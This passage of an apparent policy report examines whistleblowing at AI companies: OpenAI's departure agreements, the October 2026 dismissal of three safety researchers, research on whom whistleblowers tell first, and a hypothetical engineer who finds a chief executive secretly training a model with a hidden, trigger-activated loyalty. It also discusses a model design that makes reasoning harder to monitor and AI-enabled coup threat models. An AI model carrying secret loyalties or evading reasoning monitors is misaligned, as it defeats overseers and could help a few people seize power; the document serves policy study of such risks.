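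On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported on these agreements. Altman responded the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the threat. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard departure papers. It also released former staff from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his shares, and in June he signed the Right to Warn letter.

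This is the clearest OpenAI case of press coverage quickly changing the company's conduct, but it is unusual. Kokotajlo had already left, so the company could not dismiss him, and the journalists had documents to work from. Vox could also publish the contract terms at issue without revealing how any model worked. An engineer warning about a hidden flaw in a model would find it harder to produce evidence that was both convincing and safe to publish.

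### Complaints to the SEC and the state attorneys general

Anonymous whistleblowers instead complained to the SEC about the same agreements and wrote to its chairman asking for an investigation. In July 2024, Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to journalists. The allegations therefore reached the SEC first, then Congress and then the public.

The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any SEC award. If so, the agreements would probably have broken the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticism. Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns* presented both criticism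 of the company's haste and the view that it had always put safety first.

The second part of that reply was true, because the change in May came before the letter became public. In 2024 the SEC announced no charges over the agreements. That October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The complaint may have encouraged this, but so may the Right to Warn letter and questions from senators.

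In April 2025 former employees joined an open letter urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. Fortune reported that the signatories argued the plan would remove OpenAI from its nonprofit parent's control and weaken both officials' power to oversee the company. By publishing the letter, they told the authorities and the public at the same time. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited discussions with both attorneys general and civic leaders. The attorneys general could press for this because they already had legal power over the nonprofit's assets.

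### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI let two outside safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. METR published its report in late August.

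On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. This alarmed some safety staff, who often read a model's written reasoning to check for misbehaviour. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source.

In September, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Free Press Journal, OpenAI's security team called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and found that some of the chats used disappearing messages.

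OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI has given few details about the dismissals. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). One of its research leaders wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," in an internal memo that OpenAI shared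 with NPR.

### The researchers' reply

Korbak, Balesni and Wang answered on 8 October in a four-page letter, which they also posted on X. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they believed all their contact with outsiders had been within the scope of their jobs. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

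Each of them reported a different reason for the dismissal:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. The company put nothing in writing and did not tell him which messages it meant. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable, and the letter states that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
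- **Wang** said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she said the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a message by accident and reported it within minutes.

The letter urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and support open discussion between its safety staff and external researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations, so the public dispute is mostly about what the three did and why the company dismissed them.

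In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers see a contradiction in OpenAI's conduct. On 12 September, Altman had called it a great idea to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Two days before the dismissals, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. It is therefore fair to ask OpenAI for a clear explanation, but the promise does not show that these particular exchanges were allowed, because a company can promise evaluators wide access and still limit which staff may share which files with them.

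The other evidence is just as hard to interpret. Someone might use disappearing messages to hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, and Sutskever used something similar to reach OpenAI's own directors. Once the messages are gone, they can't prove a leak or clear the person who sent them. Korbak's account, if accurate, conflicts with OpenAI's decision not to link the dismissals to METR. Wang's account does not involve an evaluator, so OpenAI may have dismissed people for different reasons. Until OpenAI publishes its findings or a court examines them, nobody outside the company can say whether the dismissals were retaliation.

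Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. Constantin reports that they asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. Answers could clarify the facts, but a letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige Altman to reply and cannot restore the researchers' jobs.

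### Why an outside evaluator is rarely a protected recipient

An evaluator such as METR can understand a warning about a model better than most regulators, but whistleblower laws seldom list it as a recipient of protected reports. It is a private organisation rather than an authority, it doesn't employ the company's staff, and a private conversation with one of its researchers isn't a public disclosure.

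California's section 1102.5 protects disclosures even when making them is part of the employee's job, so Korbak's role as METR's contact would not count against him. But METR is not among the recipients listed in section 1102.5 or SB 53. If an engineer reported a violation of law to METR on Monday and to the attorney general on Tuesday, only the report to the attorney general would clearly be protected.

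Some laws let a company make an evaluator part of its own reporting system. In the United Kingdom, a worker who follows a procedure the employer has authorised is treated as reporting to the employer, even if someone else receives the report. The EU directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. An AI company could use either rule to let staff report to an evaluator with legal protection, but inviting METR to study one incident probably does not create such a procedure.

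The argument is less certain under US federal law. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an internal recipient must be "working for the employer", and S. 1792 has similar wording. An evaluator hired by a company to investigate an incident might qualify. The argument would be weaker for an unpaid evaluator that reports its own conclusions, although that independence is much of what makes an evaluator useful.

A report to a qualifying recipient may still be unprotected if it concerns a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow, because such a design may break no law. OpenAI had let Redwood, the evaluator, examine records about Hugging Face, but that permission would not entitle a Redwood researcher to learn about the design of Astra.

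The simplest reform would be to protect staff who give an evaluator information within the scope of the work the company invited the evaluator to do. This would have helped Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him only for his official conversations with METR. The company could still enforce its rules against staff who passed on unrelated secrets in a private chat.

### What company policies say about order

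OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, encourages staff to bring problems to managers, the legal or human resources teams, or an anonymous hotline. It also recognises their right to report to government agencies, and does not require them to report internally first.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, allowed staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that executive. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise covers public criticism, which a hotline does not, but it does not permit staff to publish confidential information.

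Google's code of conduct covers staff at Google DeepMind. They can report to a manager, the human resources or compliance teams, or a helpline, and anyone who believes the law has been broken can go to a government agency instead. The code forbids retaliation for reporting a possible violation. Like OpenAI's policy, it does not require staff to report to either the company or the government first.

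None of these policies gives staff a general right to take confidential information to an outside evaluator, and a promise in a policy may be harder to enforce than a statute. An employee who works with an evaluator should therefore get written permission that covers what they may discuss, with whom and how. If the concern is about the executives who would grant that permission, it is safer to report the concern to an authority listed in the law.

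## What studies find about the order whistleblowers follow

Studies agree that most people who report wrongdoing at work tell their employer first, even where the law lets them go straight to a regulator. The evidence is less clear on whether internal reports get results or whether going outside leads to more retaliation, because much of it comes from people whose earlier reports had gone badly.

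### Whom people tell first

The most detailed evidence comes from *Whistleblowing*, a 2013 study by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich. The researchers coded advisers' notes on 1,000 people who phoned a British advice line for whistleblowers between August 2009 and December 2010. Of these callers, 868 had already raised their concern with somebody, and the researchers recorded whom they told on each of their first four attempts.

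About nine in ten had started inside the organisation. Just over half went to their line manager and 22% to someone higher up. Only 31 people began with a regulator, and four with the media. British law did not require them to report internally before going to a regulator. The charity's advice can't explain the pattern either. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017), a deeper analysis of the same calls, found that only 5% of callers had phoned the charity before raising their concern with anyone.

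People were slow to go outside the organisation. Of the 484 who raised the concern a second time, 72% again chose someone inside, as did 60% of the 142 who tried a third time. The split between inside and outside became about even on the fourth attempt, which only 22 people reached. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think people look for a more independent listener each time, such as their manager's boss, then an auditor or hotline, then a regulator.

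Surveys of Australian public servants found an even stronger preference for internal reports. According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 97% of reports began internally and 90% stayed internal. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* describes the national research project that included the surveys. Because the surveys questioned staff in general rather than people looking for help, they are more representative than calls to an advice line. But they covered only government workers, and the two surveys recorded the order of reports differently.

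According to the SEC's figure for 2016, most whistleblower award recipients had reported internally first, but there is no comparable recent figure. The SEC left the proportion out of its annual report for 2022 after including it in every earlier one, according to *Going Darker*, a law review article. The figure was never a good guide to whistleblowers in general, because it covers only people whose information led to large penalties, and the SEC's rules reward staff who report internally first. It also leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem, since they had no reason to contact the SEC.

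Many people do not think of their first report as whistleblowing. Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers for a 1999 study, which Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarise. Many had become whistleblowers almost by accident. They told a line manager and then senior management, each time expecting someone to put things right, and considered an outside authority only after that. People who volunteer for such interviews may have had unusually bad experiences. Still, the finding makes the Dodd-Frank rule look harsh, because an employee may lose protection by telling a manager before realising they need it.

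### Whether anyone acts on an internal report

Vandekerckhove and Phillips also looked at what callers thought each report had achieved. In the table, a good result means that the wrongdoing stopped or the caller had confidence in an investigation.

| Who received the report | Good result after a first report | Good result after a second report |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% of 349 | 14% of 50 |
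| Higher management | 20% of 153 | 13% of 113 |
| Specialist channel, such as internal audit or a hotline | 38% of 21 | 31% of 26 |
| Regulator | 53% of 19 | 59% of 32 |
| Other outside body, such as a professional body or charity | 64% of 14 | 53% of 32 |

Reports to regulators had much better results than reports to managers, but most of the good results were unfinished investigations. None of the 19 people who went to a regulator first said that the wrongdoing had stopped, compared with two of the 32 who went to a regulator second. The researchers knew the result of only three first reports to journalists, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

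The sample also makes managers look worse than they are. Suppose 100 employees each tell their manager about a safety fault, and managers fix 80 of the faults within a week. Only the other 20 employees phone an advice line. A study of those calls would find that managers never act, although they fixed four out of five faults. The same bias affects reports to regulators, but probably less, because an investigation takes long enough for a worried employee to call before it ends.

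Vandekerckhove and James (2013), in *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework*, also concluded that reports to a regulator were more successful. They used the same 868 cases, so this is not independent support. The advice line learned the final outcome in only 62 cases. According to Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, the wrongdoing eventually stopped in 54% of those cases, but 85% of the whistleblowers were still struggling in some way, for example because they had lost their job or heard nothing back.

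Older American research is divided on whether internal or outside reports are more effective. Dworkin and Baucus studied 33 legal cases of people dismissed for whistleblowing and found that internal reports usually failed, partly because most of these employees had complained to managers who were involved in the wrongdoing. Outside reports more often led to investigations or changes. But legal cases probably underrepresent successful internal reports, because people whose employer listened to them seldom end up in court. Miceli and Near compared internal and external reports in three studies of US federal employees and North American auditors, and found no significant difference in effectiveness.

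Evidence from companies is more favourable to internal reporting than evidence from individual whistleblowers. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In an earlier article for a general audience, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) argued that a large number of reports is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early, and does not necessarily mean a company has more problems.

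That explanation is plausible, but the study shows only a correlation. Good managers may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the reports themselves might prevent few of the fines. The data came from NAVEX Global, a company that sells reporting systems, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. An employee also can't use an average across companies to predict whether one particular report will work.

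### Whether going outside brings more retaliation

A 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that people who reported externally suffered more retaliation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips point out that the analysis ignored the order in which people reported and treated all kinds of retaliation alike. An employer might nonetheless use the finding to warn staff against reporting externally.

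Studies that record only the last recipient of a report can misclassify retaliation. For example, a company might demote an engineer for complaining to a manager, then dismiss them after they contact a regulator. These studies would count this as retaliation against an external whistleblower, though it began with the internal report. Rothschild and Miethe found that such retaliation often turned a worried employee into a determined opponent of the company. Rodney Smith suggested in 2014 that people who go outside late suffer more because their dispute has already gone badly, while those who go outside first suffer for ignoring the proper channels.

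In the British calls, dismissal became more common as disputes went on. About 60% of callers mentioned no response from management, good or bad. Among those who did mention one, Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich found that 24% were dismissed after the first report, 29% after the second and 32% after the third. Demotion, suspension and other formal punishments were more common than dismissal after each report.

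Vandekerckhove and Phillips tested the same study's data for statistical significance and found no convincing difference between regulators and other recipients. In the raw figures, people who went to a regulator were dismissed less often. After a first report to higher management, 32% of those who got a response lost their jobs, compared with nobody who had gone to a regulator, but the percentages for regulators would fit a group of only seven people. After a second report the gap was smaller, at 25% for higher management and 16% for regulators. So the British evidence does not show that going to a regulator is safer, but it gives no reason to think it is more dangerous.

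Dworkin and Baucus found that employers tended to dismiss internal whistleblowers immediately and external ones after a while. Since everyone in their sample had lost their job, the study can't show which group was at greater risk of dismissal.

### What is known about AI company staff

A survey of AI workers by the marketing firm Movchan Agency is about workers staying silent, not the order in which they report concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up seemed professionally risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares in the company.

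These figures don't show that workers never raised their concerns, since someone who keeps quiet in a meeting may write to a manager that afternoon. The question also combined safety with accuracy, so a worker who doubted a sales claim and one who feared a catastrophe would give the same answer. The survey still suggests why studies of people who report miss so much, since they leave out those who stay silent. Their fears may also differ from those of the British callers, few of whom probably had valuable shares to lose.

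*Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign post, reports from interviews that many current and former staff at leading AI companies did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The campaigners still expect staff to raise most risks internally first, which would fit the British and Australian results.

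AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey that asks more directly about barriers and disclosure channels. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and was still collecting answers in June 2026. Staff who choose to answer a whistleblower support group's survey may be more worried, or more willing to speak, than their colleagues. AIWI has also published six named cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies. These accounts can show what happened to particular people, but not how often it happens.

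### What a required internal report would change

If nine in ten people already tell their employer first, a law requiring it can change the behaviour of only the remaining tenth. Some of them may have misunderstood what they saw. But a requirement without good exceptions is hardest on people whose manager is the wrongdoer.

A rule that requires staff to report internally first can also harm people who did so. An engineer may have raised the problem in a corridor conversation that the manager later denies. Where the law does not require an earlier report, the engineer can go to a regulator without having to prove that the conversation took place.

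Most employees would report internally even without a requirement to do so. Supporters could argue that a requirement therefore places no extra burden on most of them, but it is also less necessary, because employers usually get a chance to correct the problem anyway. None of these studies measures the effect of a requirement. A better test would compare reports in France before and after 2022, when the country stopped requiring employees to go to their employer first.

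Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that whistleblowing might succeed more often if someone outside the organisation were involved earlier. Their results are too uncertain to prove this, but they support letting people contact a regulator without having to wait until two or three managers have failed to act.

Anonymous hotlines are less able to hide a person's identity when that person has already raised the concern elsewhere. Of the 66 callers whose last recorded report went to a specialist channel, only 12 had gone there first. Most had already told somebody, often a manager, who could then guess who made the new report. An AI company's anonymous channel would do little to hide the identity of a researcher who had objected to the same test results in a meeting the week before.

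### When the wrongdoer runs the company

In 72% of the British cases the wrongdoer was senior to the whistleblower, but this could mean a ward manager or a head teacher as easily as a chief executive. If it is a ward manager or head teacher, someone higher up can usually step in. If it is the chief executive, an employee who reports up the usual hierarchy soon reaches the wrongdoer, and then only the board is left.

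Even a very senior position may not help a whistleblower. Vandekerckhove and Phillips mention Michael Woodford, the chief executive of the Japanese company Olympus, who questioned payments to obscure firms in the Cayman Islands. After he raised the payments with his executive team and then with the board, the company removed him from the post. He then took the matter to shareholders, some of whom demanded an investigation. The British study included only 22 executives who had raised a concern, so it offers little evidence about people in his position.

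Companies whose leaders misbehave may also have the weakest internal channels. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines a Clear Return on Investment* quotes Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with weaker governance, rapid growth or signs of manipulated earnings used their reporting systems less. Leading AI companies have grown rapidly. Stubben and Welch found good results at companies with active systems, so those results may not apply to a company whose own executives have something to hide.

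Who runs the reporting channel also matters. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. That conflict of interest is most serious when the lawyers answer to the person accused.

The British callers mostly dealt with slower problems too. The wrongdoing was recurring in 86% of cases, and it had lasted between six months and two years in a third of the cases where the researchers knew its duration. That left time to try a line manager, then a director, then a regulator. AI company staff who discover a secret change to a model that ships next week don't have time to go through those steps.

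The good results from regulators may depend on the kind of workplace. About 29% of the callers worked in health or social care, and 1% in science and technology. An inspector can visit a care home and count the staff on duty, but to check whether an AI model has a hidden loyalty to its maker's chief executive, a regulator needs access to the model and people who know how to test it.

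## How the legal sequences would run when company leaders act within days

Many callers to the British advice line had months to try one recipient after another, but the engineer in San Francisco has ten days. On a Monday, the engineer learned that the chief executive had secretly arranged for a model to be trained to favour the executive's instructions. The model goes to a government customer on Thursday of the following week.

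Below, the Monday is day 0 and the delivery is day 10. The company is private and earns enough to be a large frontier developer under SB 53. It dismisses the engineer on day 0, as soon as it learns of a report. This is the worst case, and it makes the deadlines easier to count.

### Whether there is a breach to report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that whistleblower protections tend to apply when a person raises an appropriate topic and follows established reporting protocols. The topic may be the harder condition to meet here, because SB 53 does not prohibit training a model to be loyal to one person.

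The most promising violation to report is a breach of the company's own safety framework. *California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to comply with its published framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The chief executive is an internal party, and the secret training modified the weights. If the framework requires two named officers to approve every change to a model, and the executive acted without their approval, the company has probably broken the law. Any employee may report that under section 1102.5.

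The company would answer that anything its chief executive orders is authorised. That argument is untested. It would be weak if the company's framework sets out who approves changes and makes no exception for the chief executive, but much stronger if the company has promised only "appropriate controls" in the framework.

The delivery may create another breach. Handing the model to a customer counts as deployment, so the company must publish a transparency report by day 10. A false statement in that report about how the company manages catastrophic risk would be illegal. But on day 0 the company may not have published anything, so it could argue that the engineer complained about a violation that had not happened. If the company has already assured the customer in writing that the model has no hidden behaviour, the engineer can report a suspected fraud at once.

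An engineer in the European Union might find it easier to identify a breach. METR's (2026) comparison of AI safety laws lists harmful manipulation among the risks covered by the AI Act, but not among those covered by SB 53. A model that quietly steers officials towards an executive's wishes looks a lot like manipulation. But if the company sells the model only to an American agency, it could argue that the AI Act does not apply to that model.

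### The calendar

The calendar assumes that the engineer reports on day 0. It counts a month as about 30 days and ignores public holidays.

| Day | Event or deadline | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer reports and loses the job | Everywhere |
| 7 | The employer or national authority must acknowledge the report | EU |
| 7 | Last day to ask an employment tribunal for interim relief | UK |
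| 9 | The AI Office should acknowledge the report | EU |
| **10** | **The customer receives the model** | **Everywhere** |
| 18 | The AI Office should say whether it can handle the case | EU |
| 30 | First monthly update on an anonymous internal report | California |
| 90 | Latest date for sharing that report with directors whom it does not accuse | California |
| 90 | Normal limit for an authority's feedback; the employer has until about day 97 | EU |
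| 120 | Last day to send an internal report to the SEC and keep its original date for an award | US |
| 180 | Last day for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint about the dismissal | US, listed companies |
| 180 | Approximate limit for an authority's feedback in exceptional cases | EU |

Before day 10, the only replies due are acknowledgements. A company in Berlin could meet every feedback deadline by acknowledging the report on day 7 and writing on day 97 that it was considering an enquiry, even though it had delivered the model on day 10. The deadlines are upper limits, and a recipient who takes the report seriously can act on day 0.

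SB 53's deadlines for companies to report critical safety incidents probably would not help, because most kinds of incident qualify only after harm has occurred, and the hidden training has not yet hurt anyone.

### Three courses in California

If the engineer tells only the company and waits, Section 1102.5 protects the report, whether it goes to a manager or to the chief executive. Another California law, SB 497, treats any punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation by default. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends that other laws do the same. The engineer would have a fairly strong claim over the dismissal, but the customer would still receive the altered model unless somebody at the company stopped it.

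The anonymous channel is a poor choice for a problem that has to be dealt with within ten days, since the directors may not see the report for three months. Ganz and Koch think the board should govern such channels independently of executives and company lawyers, and that staff should ideally be able to use them to reach the board directly, but SB 53 doesn't require either.

The engineer could still email the independent directors. A single director might not count as "a person with authority over the employee" under section 1102.5, because a board can dismiss a chief executive but one director usually cannot give an engineer orders. Writing to the whole board would make it easier to argue that the report went to someone with authority, but the chief executive may be a board member.

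If the engineer writes to the attorney general and a manager on the same day, Section 1102.5 protects both reports, and neither report weakens the protection for the other. The engineer can send the letter to the attorney general an hour earlier, so that an outsider has the details before the company can cut off the engineer's access to them.

The customer is another outside recipient, and could matter more by day 10. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures to "a government or law enforcement agency" and does not require the agency to be a regulator. If a California state agency is buying the model, the engineer could warn it directly, and the agency could postpone delivery while it tested the model. A court might have to decide whether an agency still qualifies when acting as a buyer, but the plain wording favours the engineer. If somebody at the agency may have asked for the hidden loyalty,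 the attorney general is the safer recipient.

Finally, suppose the engineer calls a newspaper on day 0 and tells nobody else. The article might well stop the delivery. But no California statute expressly protects the call, so the engineer would probably have to rely on the public policy claim, which is hard to win.

### The same ten days elsewhere

These answers assume that the engineer reasonably believes there is a breach or danger of the kind that the local law covers.

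| Where the engineer works | Inside first, then wait | Company and authority on day 0 | Press on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, private company | Yes | Yes | No express protection |
| San Francisco, listed company | Yes, with federal protection for reports of fraud | Yes, with more federal protection if the SEC hears first | No express protection |
| EU office | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the facts meet Article 15 |
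| New York | Yes | Only if an exception to the notice duty applies | No express protection |
| London | Yes | Yes, if the authority is a prescribed person for the subject | Only under section 43G or 43H |

**EU office.** AIWI says the directive protects people whose contracts come under EU law, so someone working in Dublin for a few months on a California contract might not qualify. For an engineer with a French or German contract, the best argument for going to the press on day 0 is probably concealment, because the chief executive has already hidden the training once.

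**New York.** Reporting to the company and the attorney general on the same day is risky. An engineer who emails a manager and then the attorney general five minutes later has hardly given the company a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem, so the engineer needs one of the exceptions. Someone who relies on the exception for concealment may weaken that claim by also telling the company, because its lawyers will ask why the engineer warned the people who were supposedly going to destroy the evidence.

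In London, the engineer can report a suspected fraud to the Serious Fraud Office and the company on the same day. Warning the customer is riskier than in California, because a government department that buys a model is not usually a prescribed person for fraud by the seller. The engineer would probably have to meet the same conditions as for a disclosure to the press.

If the fraud at a listed company also deceives investors, the engineer should write to the SEC before speaking to a manager, even if both happen on the same day, because Dodd-Frank does not protect someone who is dismissed before writing to the agency. It is debatable whether Sarbanes-Oxley covers a fraud on the customer alone.

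If the customer is a federal agency, the engineer has further protections even at a private company. The contractor statutes protect a warning to the official who oversees the contract. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, also protects lawful efforts to stop such fraud, including those made inside the company. To use that Act, the engineer would have to connect the hidden loyalty to the company's requests for payment.

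### Secret loyalties and small groups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that lawmakers and companies should take cases like this example seriously, though one could object that it is too strange to guide the law. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and any of them could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of that work instead.

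The paper describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. If a company uses a secretly loyal model to build its next models, those could inherit the loyalty, and some of them might eventually run military equipment. So the engineer's case could matter a good deal even if the first altered model does little harm.

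This argument matters for whistleblowing because anyone needed to carry out a plan might also report it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, gives a hypothetical in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Some of them could begin to use it to gain power. If only five people know about a plan, an anonymous report by one of them does little to hide who made it. A manager outside the group may also be unable to check whether the report is true.

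Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is much less worried about scenarios that depend on extremely powerful AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology whose effects will spread gradually, as electricity's did. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track, and advises people to "worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". He also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power.

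That last point is a good reason to be wary of emergency powers, but not of whistleblowing, which makes it harder for a few people to control what others know. People who worry about unchecked companies also have a reason to let staff report concerns without going through the chief executive.

Davidson does not treat a coup as the likely outcome either. The Cognitive Revolution podcast page *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives an estimate of 10% over the next 30 years, or about 0.35% a year if spread evenly. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons both to lower and to raise the estimate. According to the post, competitors were likely to catch up quickly after Anthropic's Mythos model showed strong hacking abilities, which would make exclusive access harder to keep, but a smaller group could now cause targeted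 political disruption.

The case for letting the engineer report outside the company holds whichever of these people is right, because executives can hide an ordinary fraud too, and an employee who has to tell them about it first faces the same problem. The likelihood of a coup matters more for whether the law should protect immediate warnings to the public, which could do more harm.

### What a required sequence gains

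The best argument for telling the company first is speed, since a manager can pause the delivery without a court order. The company also has people who understand the training records. Singer and colleagues note that frontier AI companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, which is one reason SB 53 lets them design their own risk management.

A colleague could also clear up a mistake in five minutes, for example if the safety team had planted the hidden loyalty as a test. And if the report stays inside the company, nobody outside learns the training method or the phrase that triggers the loyalty.

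These are good reasons to tell somebody at the company, but weaker reasons to make legal protection depend on telling the company first. An engineer who reports to a manager and the attorney general on the same day still gives the manager a chance to pause the delivery or explain the mistake. The engineer can then forward the explanation to the attorney general. The technical details need not become public. Under SB 53, the attorney general must strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security before passing a covered employee's report to other parts of government.

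Reporting to both can take up officials' time with a misunderstanding that the company could have resolved, and managers may trust staff less if every question is also sent to the attorney general. For a minor fault with no deadline, asking the manager first usually makes sense.

The case for reporting internally is weaker when the chief executive is the suspect, because the report may warn them. Even an honest manager may take the complaint to the chief executive, because that is how the company normally handles serious problems. The engineer would do better to tell only the authority and let it decide whether to ask for records before the company knows. California law, the EU directive and UK law all allow this if the authority is one they recognise.

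A legislature could still require an internal report in ordinary cases. But then it would have to write exceptions that an engineer can apply correctly on day 0, probably without a lawyer.

### Exceptions for urgency and concealment

An exception for urgency fits the engineer's case less well than the ten-day deadline suggests, because the harm may not be imminent even though the delivery is. The customer might use the model for months before the executive gives it a harmful instruction, and could switch it off if somebody disclosed the loyalty in the meantime. The company's lawyer would therefore argue that there was no imminent danger on day 0.

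The engineer could reply that the danger becomes much harder to remove after day 10, because by then the customer may have copied the model into its own systems or connected it to confidential records. A law could address this with a test of whether the harm was likely to become hard to reverse before the employer or authority had to respond. That test would be easier to apply than "imminent" because the engineer could compare two dates.

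The concealment exception fits better because the chief executive has already kept the training secret, and New York law and the EU directive both require only a reasonable belief.

Requiring staff to give specific facts would prevent most of the concealment claims that employers may fear from people who simply dislike a manager. The engineer could point to a training run missing from the normal records, an instruction not to discuss it, or an unexplained change in who can open the files.

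### A public warning without technical detail

A law could also protect a limited warning to the public. The engineer might tell a journalist that the model due for delivery next Thursday was trained in ways its maker did not disclose, and that the customer should have it tested independently. The warning would omit the weights, the code and the phrase that triggers the loyalty, which the engineer could give to an authority instead.

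Leaving out these details would strengthen the engineer's case before a British tribunal or the European Court of Human Rights. In California or New York, the press would still not be a listed recipient, but the omission may reduce what the company can claim for lost trade secrets.

A short warning is also harder to believe. A journalist may refuse to publish an accusation against a chief executive without seeing evidence, and the executive may sue if the accusation is false. The engineer could show the journalist a dated message about the secret training without revealing how to reproduce it, but that message may be confidential.

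Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosures about urgent or grave danger, or about wrongdoing that nobody has addressed. They advise American legislators to leave this protection out because, they say, it would be unprecedented in the United States. They overlook the Whistleblower Protection Act, which lets many federal employees go to the press, but their advice may still be politically sensible. The omission matters most to the engineer if the listed authorities do nothing before day 10.

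### What a court can do before a full hearing

A retaliation case can take years, so the engineer may want a temporary order in the first weeks. To get one under SB 53, a covered employee must show reasonable cause to believe that illegal retaliation occurred, but does not have to prove the hidden loyalty. A dismissal within hours of a report to the attorney general would be useful evidence if the company knew about the report.

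The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from reporting. LawAI notes that any employee who faces retaliation for reporting a violation of SB 53 can seek similar relief. The engineer may therefore not need to prove that training models counts as managing their risks.

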